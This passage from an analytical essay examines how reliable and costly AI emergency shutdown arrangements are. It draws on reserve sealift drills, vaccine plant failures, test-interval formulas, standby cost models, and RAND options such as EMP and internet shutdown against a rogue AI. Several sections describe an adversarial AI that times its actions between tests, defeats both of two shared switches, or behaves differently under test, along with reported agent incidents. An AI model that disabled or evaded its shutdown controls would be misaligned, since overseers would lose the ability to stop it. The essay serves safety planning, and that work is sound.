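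Voting does not prevent mistakes that the monitors share. In the 61508 Association's formulas, the term for separate failures is three times as large for two-out-of-three voting as for a simple pair with a backup, because there are three pairs that could fail, but the terms for shared failures are identical. An AI developer might build all three monitors from the same language model, and all three could then misread the same unusual but harmless event. If one false alarm in ten affects all the monitors at once, the two-out-of-three rule causes a false activation about every two years instead of every nine. Monitors that each check something different, such as the agent's messages, network traffic and spending, would probably share fewer mistakes.

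### Ships that had to sail in five days

These formulas require failure rates, and organizations often learn the true rate only when they call on a reserve. The US military learned this way how reliable its reserve cargo ships were, which would carry its equipment to a distant war. In one early call-up, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, two ships that were supposed to be ready in five days took 60 and 131 days. Transportation Command, which runs the military's transport, responded with no-notice drills called Turbo Activation. The drills began in 1994, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, and each ship has to take on a full crew and meet its activation deadline.

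In September 2019 the command ran its largest drill, Turbo Activation 19-Plus, and called up 33 of the 61 government-owned ships at once. Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) reported, based on the command's account, that less than half of the fleet would be fully prepared to get under way for a major operation. If the demand is to sail on time and fully prepared, a ship in this fleet had a probability of failure on demand above one half. The command attributed the expected delays to "degraded readiness".

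The size of the drill mattered because it tested the resources the ships shared. DVIDS mentions that activating so many at once would strain the network that maintains and crews them, which a smaller drill could not do. When only a few ships sail, they can borrow parts and sailors from the others. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* criticizes a later mass activation because no class of ship sailed in full. A sister ship was always available for parts and possibly crew, so that drill left the fleet's crewing problem largely untested. Similarly, a cloud company that practices isolating one data center at a time, with the same six specialists, does not learn whether it could isolate five in one night.

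RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found further weaknesses in the drills. Some ships had gone through several activations and others through few or none, so the fleet's average was a poor guide to the condition of the neglected ships. The drills also did not accurately reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do on a real mission. Outdated requirements made crews maintain equipment that nobody used any more. RAND also found that the required arrival times were earlier than the rest of the delivery system could support, and recommended that the ships should not have to be readier than the rest of that system.

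Machinery ages even in an idle ship, so crews and drills cannot keep the fleet ready forever. The DoD Inspector General (2025) describes a Navy plan to extend the life of existing ships, buy used ones and build new ones. The Navy expected a gap in capacity before the new ships were ready.

### Factories without practice

At the American standby vaccine factories, the equipment was closer to ready than the staff. In 2009 a new influenza virus spread through the United States before there was enough vaccine. In response, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired two companies and a university in 2012 to set up three sites that could switch to emergency production. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, the contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic. HHS spent about $400 million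 on buildings, equipment and training programs.

Between emergencies, the sites were supposed to stay in practice by making other products. HHS (2012) announced a contract with one of the companies, Emergent BioSolutions, that included an option for "warm base maintenance". But outside manufacturers stayed away, partly because they feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and HHS placed only six small orders before the pandemic. A government review in 2018 found that two sites were using none of their available capacity and the third only 7 percent. HHS was spending about $4 million a year on orders, while officials estimated that it took $30 million to $60 million a year to keep one facility ready.

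The lack of work also made the decline harder to see. Officials told GAO that sites that were not making anything were hard to assess, so their inspections became less thorough. They also avoided formally declaring the sites ready, since that would have obliged HHS to pay fees it could not afford. When the pandemic began, one site had already left the program.

HHS then paid more than $750 million to reserve the other two. Emergent's plant in Baltimore was to make vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, under a contract that required it to keep the capacity "in a state of readiness". Congressional Democrats investigated, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reports that many of the workers were temporary, with little or no pharmaceutical experience, and that the plant's head of quality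 changed twice within eight months. Bacteria or other microbes spoiled several batches, and in early 2021 one company's vaccine contaminated the other's. Production stopped from April to July. Staff investigators counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses by May 2022, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million that August. Regulators still released more than 180 million doses that the plant had made before the stop.

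Besides the lack of practice, management had a share in the failure. One Emergent executive wrote in 2020 that he had been warning colleagues about poor quality systems for years. The investigation came from one party and concerned a contract awarded under the other party's president, but the nonpartisan GAO independently concluded that underuse had kept the sites from developing the skills they needed. The vaccines also differed from the influenza vaccine the sites had prepared for, which raises Betts's question of what a reserve is ready for.

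The formula λT/2 assumes that someone repairs whatever a test finds, so a test changes nothing if everyone involved needs the reserve too badly to take it out of service. In April 2020, before the contract, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found that Emergent had not trained employees properly. In June, the agency told the company that the plant was not ready for commercial production. Emergent started anyway in late July, before it had fixed all the problems.

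### How long a test of an AI shutdown stays valid

Software does not wear out, so a shutdown command that worked yesterday will normally work today if nothing around it has changed. The formulas therefore need some care when the switch is a program. IEC 61508 applies them to random hardware failures and handles programming errors through rules for how engineers design and check a system.

At an AI company, much of what the shutdown command depends on changes every month. Engineers release new models and move them to other data centers, passwords expire, staff leave, and customers connect agents to new tools. Someone may retire the older model that was meant to be the fallback. Any of these changes can break the shutdown, even if no one alters the command itself. If the company makes one major change a month and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking the shutdown unnoticed, there is a 46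 percent chance that it is broken by the end of the year, so a successful test in January is weak evidence that the shutdown will work in December.

This is a reason to test after every major change, with scheduled tests only as a backstop. Automatic partial tests can run with every software release, as other software tests already do. Staff need to be tested too, because a written procedure does not replace practice. A new duty officer who has never ordered a shutdown is in the same position as a temporary worker in a vaccine plant. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers define how staff should escalate an emergency and hold regular exercises to check that the process works. A full exercise would continue until someone outside the shutdown team had confirmed that the system had stopped, and until the fallback had handled real work for a few hours.

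Nobody knows λ for an AI shutdown. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a common data handbook in which Norwegian oil and gas companies share their experience. AI developers have no such collection, and the value of 0.1 used here is only an example. Drills could supply the data, but slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a shutdown fails less than one time in 20, a company would need 59 successful drills in a row. At one a month, that would take almost five years, and the company would have replaced most of the system several times by then. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 succeeded under real conditions, but a single success is compatible with a high failure rate.

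The formulas are therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for certifying one. A developer can see without knowing λ that monthly tests leave a twelfth as many hidden failures as yearly tests, or that a backup on the same network adds little. A regulator who wanted proof that a shutdown would fail less than once in a thousand emergencies would have to accept assumptions no one has checked.

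### An adversary that picks its moment

The main objection to these formulas is that they treat the timing of emergencies as random, while some emergencies involve an adversary. The average λT/2 makes sense only if an emergency is as likely to come the day after a test as the day before one. A capable adversary, whether a human attacker or an AI system working against its operators, could choose when to act.

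How much this matters depends on the emergency. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes of loss of control. One is misalignment, in which the system pursues something its developers did not intend. The other is what they call pure malfunctions, which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers solve the alignment problem. A system does not choose when it malfunctions, so the formulas suit malfunctions reasonably well, as they do most requests to shut down a product for legal or commercial reasons.

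An adversary who chooses the worst moment between tests can only about double the average probability that the switch has failed. That moment is just before the next test, when the probability is almost 0.1 with yearly tests and below 0.01 with monthly tests. A test that takes the switch out of service is a bigger problem, because the switch is certain not to work for those two hours. An operator who expects an adversary should therefore never test its only switch while the system is running.

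The assumption of independence is more vulnerable. Two switches have a combined probability of failure of 0.003 only if nothing makes them fail together, and an adversary would want both to fail. Colgan and colleagues make the same point about their ladder. A value of β estimated from ordinary accidents does not account for an adversary who deliberately makes both switches fail.

Operators can still prepare for a switch to fail. Electricity grid operators plan to maintain supply after losing any single large component, however unlikely the loss. A developer could likewise assume that its best switch has failed and check whether the rest would be enough. If it had three switches with nothing in common, the remaining two would have a probability of about 0.003 of both failing. An adversary who took over a network shared by a developer's only two switches would leave it with no working switch.

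Independent means of shutdown are therefore more valuable against an adversary than against accidents. Each must separately meet Perez's requirement that the agent be unable to alter or disable its controls. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which also reduces the number of shutdown controls it could reach. One switch is more valuable than several that the system could influence if the system has no account on it and a person can operate it without information from the system.

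Unannounced drills are another common recommendation, and their advantage is that nobody can prepare for them. In February 2021, about an hour before government inspectors toured the Baltimore vaccine plant, Emergent employees removed tags that marked two containers as having a possible quality problem, then put them back that evening. An AI company whose staff know the date of a drill can similarly make sure that the best engineers are on duty and the phones are charged. However, random timing makes a hidden failure more likely on average. If drills come at random, once a year on average, the probability of a hidden failure is about 0.09 at any time, which is almost twice the average under a fixed yearly schedule and only slightly lower than on that schedule's worst day. Combining frequent scheduled tests of the equipment with occasional surprise drills for the staff would catch failures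 in both.

In a more demanding, worst-case test, a separate team plays the adversary, and the drill begins with the main switch disabled, the duty officer unreachable and some of the monitoring data wrong. The remaining staff have to stop the system with the remaining controls, then use outside evidence, such as another company's power or network readings, to prove that it has stopped. The model's own cooperation should not count toward the result. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in test environments, so a drill in which the model complies shows that the shutdown machinery works, but not whether it would work if the model resisted.

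None of these measures produces a probability. If testers fail to defeat a shutdown, a more capable adversary might still succeed. A developer could honestly report a figure such as 0.01 for malfunctions, with the assumptions behind it, and separately list the worst cases its staff had practiced, including those in which they had failed to stop the system.

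## What continuous standby costs, and when a graded arrangement is cheaper

A graded arrangement is a compromise between hot and cold standby. Readiness stays low on ordinary days, rises when warnings appear, and falls afterwards. Which of the three is cheapest depends on how often emergencies happen, how much harm a late shutdown allows, and how often a warning comes in time.

### Staff around the clock

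*Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, gives a benchmark for staffing. An engineer on call typically has five minutes to respond if users depend directly on the service, and 30 if the problem is less urgent. A single site needs at least eight engineers if two are always on call and nobody spends more than a quarter of their time on call. Google prefers two sites that hand over to each other so that nobody works nights, with at least six engineers at each, or at least 12 in total.

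Eight engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on call, and do other work the rest of the time, cost the equivalent of two full-time salaries, plus the extra pay or time off that Google gives for out-of-hours duty. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, the salaries come to $0.8 million. Having someone sit at a console costs more than having someone carry a phone. A week has 168 hours, so one console takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A developer may have to fill several posts, including a duty officer and someone to start the fallback.

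Google also limits on-call engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each incident takes six hours on average, including the work of finding the cause and preventing a repeat. False alarms take less time, but according to Google, engineers who get minor alerts every hour may start to give serious ones too little attention.

A team that handled only AI shutdowns might have the opposite problem and go years without an incident. Google considers that harmful too, because engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system, become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. It therefore wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and it adds exercises and a yearly multi-day disaster drill. A developer could save money and keep its staff in practice by giving the shutdown duty to engineers who already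 handle ordinary outages. They would need extra training, since an agent breaking into another company may not look like an outage.

### Fading attention

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Observers watched a pointer move around in regular steps, like a clock hand, and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

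*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, the share of trials with a target varied from 2 to 36 percent, and observers caught a smaller share of the targets when they were rare. An AI emergency would be far rarer than that, so a person watching for one may do worse than Mackworth's observers.

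Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it. They may also stop looking. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Promising not to punish false alarms might help a reluctant observer, but it would do nothing for one who is daydreaming.

Regular breaks are expensive because having two people swap every half hour doubles the staff needed for a round-the-clock console, from more than four people to more than eight. A cheaper way to keep observers alert is to insert artificial signals, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. This makes signals more common and gives the observer feedback.

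Software can monitor an AI system without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, so a developer can have it call a person only when something looks wrong. This works only if most of the calls are worth answering. Network security analysts already work this way, and most of the alerts they sift through are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Their work is still monotonous and still requires sustained attention for long periods. A developer whose monitor raises many false alarms could pay for a hot standby and get operators who are no more attentive than those on a much cheaper standby.

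### Spare systems, false activations and thieves

A fallback that takes over within minutes has to be running already, or nearly so. If the emergency concerns only the current model, an older model can run on the same machines. If the machines have to stop too, the developer needs spare ones elsewhere, which bring in little revenue while idle. The developer can save money by reserving spare machines only for customers such as hospitals. If those customers account for a fifth of the traffic, the reserve costs roughly a fifth as much as one for everyone. Engineers also have to keep the fallback usable, since an older model may need its instructions in a different format and may not work with newer tools.

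A hot standby also probably causes more false activations than a cold one. Staff have only minutes to judge an alarm, or an automatic monitor acts before they can, whereas a cold standby gives them days to discover that nothing was wrong. The harm from a false activation depends on how long the outage lasts. Outages can be long even when the original worry was real, as when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days starting in June 2026.

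If a switch lets its owner shut down an AI system within minutes, anyone who steals the owner's credentials can do the same. A thief could demand a ransom, or shut down an AI system that guards a network just before attacking it. Supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" in the United States abandoned it partly over fears that it would create a single point of failure, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. A developer can require a physical key or two people's approval for a shutdown, but either slows activation. If a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of triggering an outage that costs $100 million, the risk adds $1 million to the average yearly cost.

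### A cost model

The expected yearly cost of an arrangement is

S + F + rH

where S is the yearly standing cost, F is the average yearly cost of false activations, r is the number of emergencies per year, and H is the average harm per emergency.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost with false activations (S + F) | Harm per emergency (H) |
|---|---|---|
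| Hot | 25 | 50 |
| Graded | 4.3 | 335 |
| Cold | 2 | 1,000 |

Even a hot standby leaves some harm, because it sometimes fails. If each failure caused as much harm as a cold response, a switch that failed in one emergency out of 20 would account for the entire remaining harm of 50.

The graded arrangement is at the hot level for a tenth of the year and at the cold level for the rest, so it costs 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.3. In 70 percent of emergencies, a warning comes in time and the harm is 50. In the other 30 percent, the harm is 1,000. The average harm per emergency is therefore 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 335.

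The cold and graded arrangements cost the same when 2 + 1,000r = 4.3 + 335r, which gives r = 2.3/665, or about one emergency in 290 years. Graded and hot cost the same when 4.3 + 335r = 25 + 50r, which gives r = 20.7/285, or about one in 14 years. Cold is cheapest when emergencies are rarer than one in 290 years, graded is cheapest between one in 290 and one in 14 years, and hot is cheapest when they are more frequent than that.

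| Emergencies | Hot | Graded | Cold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5 years | 35.0 | 71.3 | 202.0 | Hot |
| One in 10 years | 30.0 | 37.8 | 102.0 | Hot |
| One in 20 years | 27.5 | 21.1 | 52.0 | Graded |
| One in 50 years | 26.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 | Graded |
| One in 100 years | 25.5 | 7.7 | 12.0 | Graded |
| One in 500 years | 25.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Cold |

*Invented example. Expected yearly cost in $ million.*

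A company choosing only between hot and cold would pick cold if emergencies came less often than about once in 41 years. At one emergency in 50 years, cold would cost 22, twice as much as the graded arrangement.

All of this advantage comes from the warnings. In the example, the company is ready for 70 percent of emergencies while paying for readiness on 10 percent of days. If it chose those days at random, it would be ready for only 10 percent of emergencies, and the graded arrangement would never be cheaper than both of the others.

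The more often emergencies occur, the more reliable warnings must be for a graded arrangement to be cheaper than hot standby. At one emergency every ten years, hot standby costs 30 and the graded arrangement costs 104.3 − 95p, where p is the share of emergencies in which warning comes in time. The graded arrangement is therefore cheaper only if p is above 78 percent. Even if raising readiness cost nothing, p would still have to be above 76 percent, because most of the cost comes from emergencies that arrive without warning.

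The company could also keep a warm standby instead of a cold one as its everyday level. Suppose this costs 5 a year and the harm from an emergency without warning is 400. The graded arrangement then costs 7 a year, and its average harm is 155 per emergency. With one emergency every ten years, the total is 22.5 a year, compared with 30 for hot standby, even though the warnings are no better than before.

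### Where the model can mislead

Nobody knows r for AI emergencies, and the break-even points also depend on other guesses. The graded arrangement has some margin for error because it remains cheapest over a 21-fold range of rates. Since costs rise in proportion to r, a company should use the average of all the rates it considers possible, weighted by probability, rather than the rate it considers most likely. Suppose it gives an 85 percent chance to a rate of one emergency in 200 years and a 15 percent chance to one in two years. The average is about one in 13 years, and hot standby is cheapest, even though the company thinks emergencies are probably very rare.

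An average harm of 1,000 may also leave out a small chance of much worse harm. If one late shutdown in a hundred led to harm of 100,000, or $100 billion, the average harm under cold standby would nearly double, and hot standby would become cheaper than the graded arrangement at about one emergency every 28 years, instead of one every 14. For harm that nobody can reverse, such as deaths on a large scale or a permanent loss of control, it may be a mistake to put a dollar figure into the formula at all, because averaging over many years assumes that society can recover from the worst one.

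The formula also treats emergencies as unrelated, but one may lead to another. The same flaw may exist in many copies of a model, and criminals may imitate an attack that worked. If two emergencies came on the same night, even a hot standby might not have enough staff for both. If the second came a few weeks after the first, a graded arrangement would do better than the formula implies, because the company would still be on alert. If emergencies always came in such pairs, and the company were ready for 70 percent of the first ones and all of the second, it would be ready for 85 percent overall. That is enough for a graded arrangement to beat a hot standby when there is an average of one emergency in ten years.

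### Fallbacks and the willingness to stop

The harm in the formula depends on when someone decides to stop the system, and people hesitate when stopping is expensive. Suppose an official thinks an AI system has a one in ten chance of being out of control, and that stopping it now would prevent $40 million of harm if it is. The expected benefit of stopping is $4 million, so the official should wait if an outage costs $5 million, but stop the system if a fallback cuts that cost to $1 million.

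Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to have a tested way of switching customers to a weaker but more trustworthy system, much as hospitals must have backup power. For example, if a developer learned that copies of its newest model might be planning a cyberattack together, it would notify the customers who used the model to defend their networks. It would reformat their requests for an older model and send them there instead. The customers would bring in human security experts to make up for the weaker model. The developer would restore the newest model once it had understood the threat and fixed the problem.

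The older model must not share the flaw that caused the emergency, but it might if the same developer trained it on much of the same data. For some tasks, a manual procedure may be the only independent fallback. The proposal leaves open which fallback is best for each use.

If stops cost less, officials would probably order them more often, acting on weaker evidence. If a fallback cuts the cost of each false activation to a fifth, the total cost of false activations still falls unless they become at least five times as common.

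Gruetzemacher extends the argument from one company's customers to whole societies. He sorts responses to a loss of control into three classes. Class 0 is limited to a single data center, Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure such as networks and groups of data centers, and Class 2 shuts down infrastructure on a large scale, including power. He considers a class justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. A shutdown is therefore justified earlier if preparation has made it less harmful.

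He calls this preparation resilience to containment, and his priorities are food, medicine and power. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary network shutdown if they know people will still eat during it. This benefit applies to shutdowns that somebody has to authorize. An automatic circuit breaker cuts connections whenever activity passes a set limit, so resilience wouldn't make it more likely to act, but would still reduce the damage it causes.

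Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. It is easier to justify to people who doubt that an AI emergency will happen, because it would also help after an earthquake or a cyberattack. Yet he writes that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, even though he considers food the easiest place to start. In the cost model, national food reserves would be a standing cost far larger than anything a developer pays for its switch, so they probably have to be justified by all the disasters they would help with.

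Fallback systems also have to last until it is safe to reconnect. An adversarial AI system may survive a shutdown in a dormant state, and Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting everything too early could bring back the original emergency. A fallback that works for two days is of limited use if engineers need three weeks to find every copy of the AI system.

### The most drastic options

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought that stopping AI in a single data center could be trivially easy, is much less confident about stopping it everywhere. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three options the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

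One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A data center might survive while the power grid failed, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth. That would leave people without the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

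Another option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system, which translates names such as google.com into numeric addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 stopped, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of their records. An AI system could use numeric addresses directly, which few people could do. Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. This would harm finance, traffic control, public safety and industrial control systems, and the rogue system would remain on the machines it had reached.

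The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work and less destructive, but nobody has built them, and people might lose control of them too. Ideally the self-copying tools would have their own kill switch, but he notes that the rogue system might find and use it.

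Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. He recommends prevention and planning with other countries, which would allow many local shutdowns instead of one global shutdown. When the targets are known, cutting power to a region or a cluster of data centers would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

He gives no dollar figures, but the cost model shows why such options should not be on hot standby. Suppose falsely activating a global internet shutdown cost $1 trillion. Even one false activation in 10,000 years would add $100 million to the average yearly cost, four times the cost of hot standby in the example. For a response this destructive, slower authorization is worth some delay. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because of what a false positive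 could do. Planning and resilience, by contrast, reduce the harm without making an accident more likely.

### Whether mandated switches are worth their cost

Critics object that a legal requirement for shutdown switches would add costs without stopping real incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organization may run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. It also argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026. In one case, several Anthropic models reached real systems because someone had left their test environment connected to the internet. In another, researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious software packages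 on a public registry to a swarm of OpenAI agents.

But an emergency shutdown is meant to end an incident sooner, not to prevent it from starting. Stopping the agents after the first hundred packages would have spared the registry most of the rest. The critics are right that this requires someone to notice, and a mandate that covers only the switch would have done little in these cases. The executive's own recommendation, the ability to revoke one agent's credentials without touching anything else, is also an emergency shutdown capacity, at low severity, and many organizations don't have it. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Software vendors have an interest in such findings, but the result suggests that not all organizations will adopt the targeted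 approach unprompted.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, with fines of up to $2 million a day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use a mandated switch in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the requirement and then stop improving.

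In the invented figures, hot standby costs $23 million a year more than cold, so 12 days of the maximum fine would wipe out the savings from choosing cold. The fine is large enough to change what companies do. But if inspectors checked only whether a switch existed, a company could avoid the fine without paying for anyone to watch the monitor or practice using the switch. Inspectors could prevent this by asking for the results of a recent full drill, including the time to a confirmed stop. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security made a related point to ITPro, arguing that a mandate could let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of a vendor's assurances.

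Thierer's other objections concern competition and abuse. American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and he worries that the cost would put American companies at a disadvantage. A cost of around $25 million a year seems unlikely to be decisive for the largest developers, but it could matter to a small company that has to employ the same eight engineers. A government might also use its shutdown power to suppress speech. Faster switches would make this problem worse, so any safeguard has to come from rules on who may order a shutdown and how they must justify it.

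The main economic argument for a mandate is that the developer pays for the standby while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the developer bears only 5 percent of the harm from each emergency but all the other costs. Every break-even rate is then 20 times as high. The developer would keep a cold standby unless emergencies came more often than about once every 14 years. At roughly that rate, society as a whole would already be better off with a hot standby.

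The same reasoning applies to an official who orders a shutdown, because customers bear most of the cost of a false activation. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards, though he also thinks clear rules would encourage companies to adopt AI. A law that fines developers for slow shutdowns but doesn't penalize unnecessary ones would correct only one of these distortions.

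## When to raise readiness, when to shut down and when to stand down

A company with a graded arrangement has to decide when to go up a level, usually with little evidence. The higher level is useless if the company waits too long, but going up at every hint of trouble means paying for a hot standby.

### Enough warning

Graded readiness levels help only if the time between the first warning and the emergency is longer than the time it takes to notice the warning, make a decision and reach the higher level.

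Suppose a monitor flags an agent's odd behavior at 8 p.m., and at 2 a.m. the agent starts copying a hospital's records to an outside server, which takes 40 minutes. If someone reads the alert when it arrives, a warm-standby team that needs four hours will be ready by midnight, while a cold-standby team that needs five days to reassemble will be ready almost five days after the records are gone. If the monitor had flagged nothing until the copying began, both teams would have been too late, and only a control that was already hot could have stopped the agent.

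The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expects this problem to be worst in the most serious cases, because AI systems act faster than people and the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. The everyday level therefore needs some automatic limits for emergencies that come without warning.

The cost model assumed that a warning comes in time in 70 percent of emergencies. That share depends on both the monitors and u. If warnings come three days ahead on average and their lead times are exponentially distributed, with many short and a few long, the share is e^(−u/3), where u is in days.

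| Time to reach the higher level (u) | Emergencies for which the company is ready |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 95% |
| 1 day | 72% |
| 5 days | 19% |
| 2 weeks | 1% |

A company that needs five days could reach 72 percent by cutting that to one day. To get the same result from better monitoring, it would need warnings that come 15 days ahead on average. It's probably easier to cut the time needed, by keeping the slow items ready at all times and leaving only the quick ones for later. Contracts with data centers, access rights and tested commands take weeks to arrange, but calling in staff and starting up a fallback may take hours.

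Some dangerous periods are also known in advance. The July 2026 incident began during a test of OpenAI's agents' hacking abilities, and OpenAI chose when to run it. A developer can raise readiness before such a test or the launch of a new model, without waiting for a sign of trouble.

### How much evidence each step needs

Let p be the probability that there is an emergency, given everything people know so far. Let C be the cost of a false step, one that someone takes when there is no emergency. Let B be the harm that the step avoids if the emergency is real, after subtracting the cost of the step itself. Acting is better than waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

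p/(1 − p) > C/B

The left side is the odds of an emergency, and new evidence changes them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in an emergency than without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the odds against an emergency were O to 1 at the start, it makes sense to act when

likelihood ratio > O × C/B

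Suppose the chance of an emergency on a given day is 1 in 1,000, so the odds against it are 999 to 1, and the avoidable harm is 1,000 units. If a needless rise in readiness does 1 unit of harm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 × 1/1,000, or about 1. A needless shutdown that does 100 units of harm requires a ratio of about 100. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely with or without an emergency, so almost any genuine sign of trouble is enough to raise readiness.

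| Chance of an emergency before the evidence | Raise readiness (cost 1) | Disconnect agents from the internet (cost 10) | Shut down (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

*Invented example. Likelihood ratio needed for each step, with an avoidable harm of 1,000.*

The monitors in the voting example each had a 5 percent chance of missing an emergency and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any given day. An alarm from one of them therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the alarm brings the chance of a real emergency to about 9 percent, which is ample for raising readiness but just short of what a shutdown requires. More than nine times in ten, the staff who come in will find no emergency. They should know this beforehand, or they may conclude that the monitor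 is broken.

If a second, independent monitor also raises the alarm, the combined ratio is 95 × 95, or about 9,000, and the company should shut the system down. If the second monitor doesn't raise the alarm, the combined ratio drops to about 5, which justifies only staying on alert. The second alarm is much weaker evidence if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

This calculation overstates the benefit of raising readiness by assuming that it averts as much harm as shutting down. Calling in the staff averts harm only if they then stop the system in time. If raising readiness averts a tenth as much harm, it needs a ratio of 10 instead of 1, which is still far below 100. This gap is the main argument for intermediate levels, because evidence of an emergency often builds up gradually. A company that can only do nothing or shut down can't act on the early signs until the ratio reaches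 100.

Nobody knows the right prior probability of an emergency. At every prior in the table, a shutdown needs 100 times as much evidence as a rise in readiness, because a needless shutdown does 100 times as much harm. The amount of evidence each step needs does depend on the prior. At 1 in 100,000, a single alarm isn't quite enough even to raise readiness. At 1 in 100, which might apply during a risky test, readiness should be up before any alarm sounds.

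The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. A developer can measure the false alarm rate within months, since almost every day passes without an emergency. But it can only use drills to estimate how often the monitor would catch a real emergency, and drills may not resemble real emergencies.

The rule also gives strange results when the harm is very large. With an avoidable harm of 1 million and a prior of 1 in 1,000, a shutdown needs a ratio of only 0.1, so the developer should switch the system off even on an ordinary day. That may be correct, but a duty officer shouldn't have to decide at night whether to run the system at all.

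### Scales for AI emergencies

A scale can turn these thresholds into levels that people recognize without doing the arithmetic. Schneier's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* compares two five-level American scales. When the DEFCON level changes, military units have specific actions to perform. The color-coded public terrorism alerts gave people no specific actions to take, which left them to worry.

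In February 2026, IST proposed a scale for loss of control, with a baseline and five levels. The scale tracks seven warning signs, including deception, unauthorized acquisition of resources and gradual drift in a model's behavior.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 (white) | No signs in research, testing or everyday use |
| 1 (green) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
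| 2 (yellow) | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3 (orange) | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 (red) | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 (black) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is on a large scale |

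IST wants the scale to help companies and governments agree on responses in advance. The scale measures danger but doesn't attach a response to any level, so each user has to add their own. IST also declines to say which level applies today.

The July incident would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. The scale also describes the state of AI in general, so the level changes over months. It could help a developer choose its everyday readiness level, but a duty officer couldn't use it to judge whether an alarm is real.

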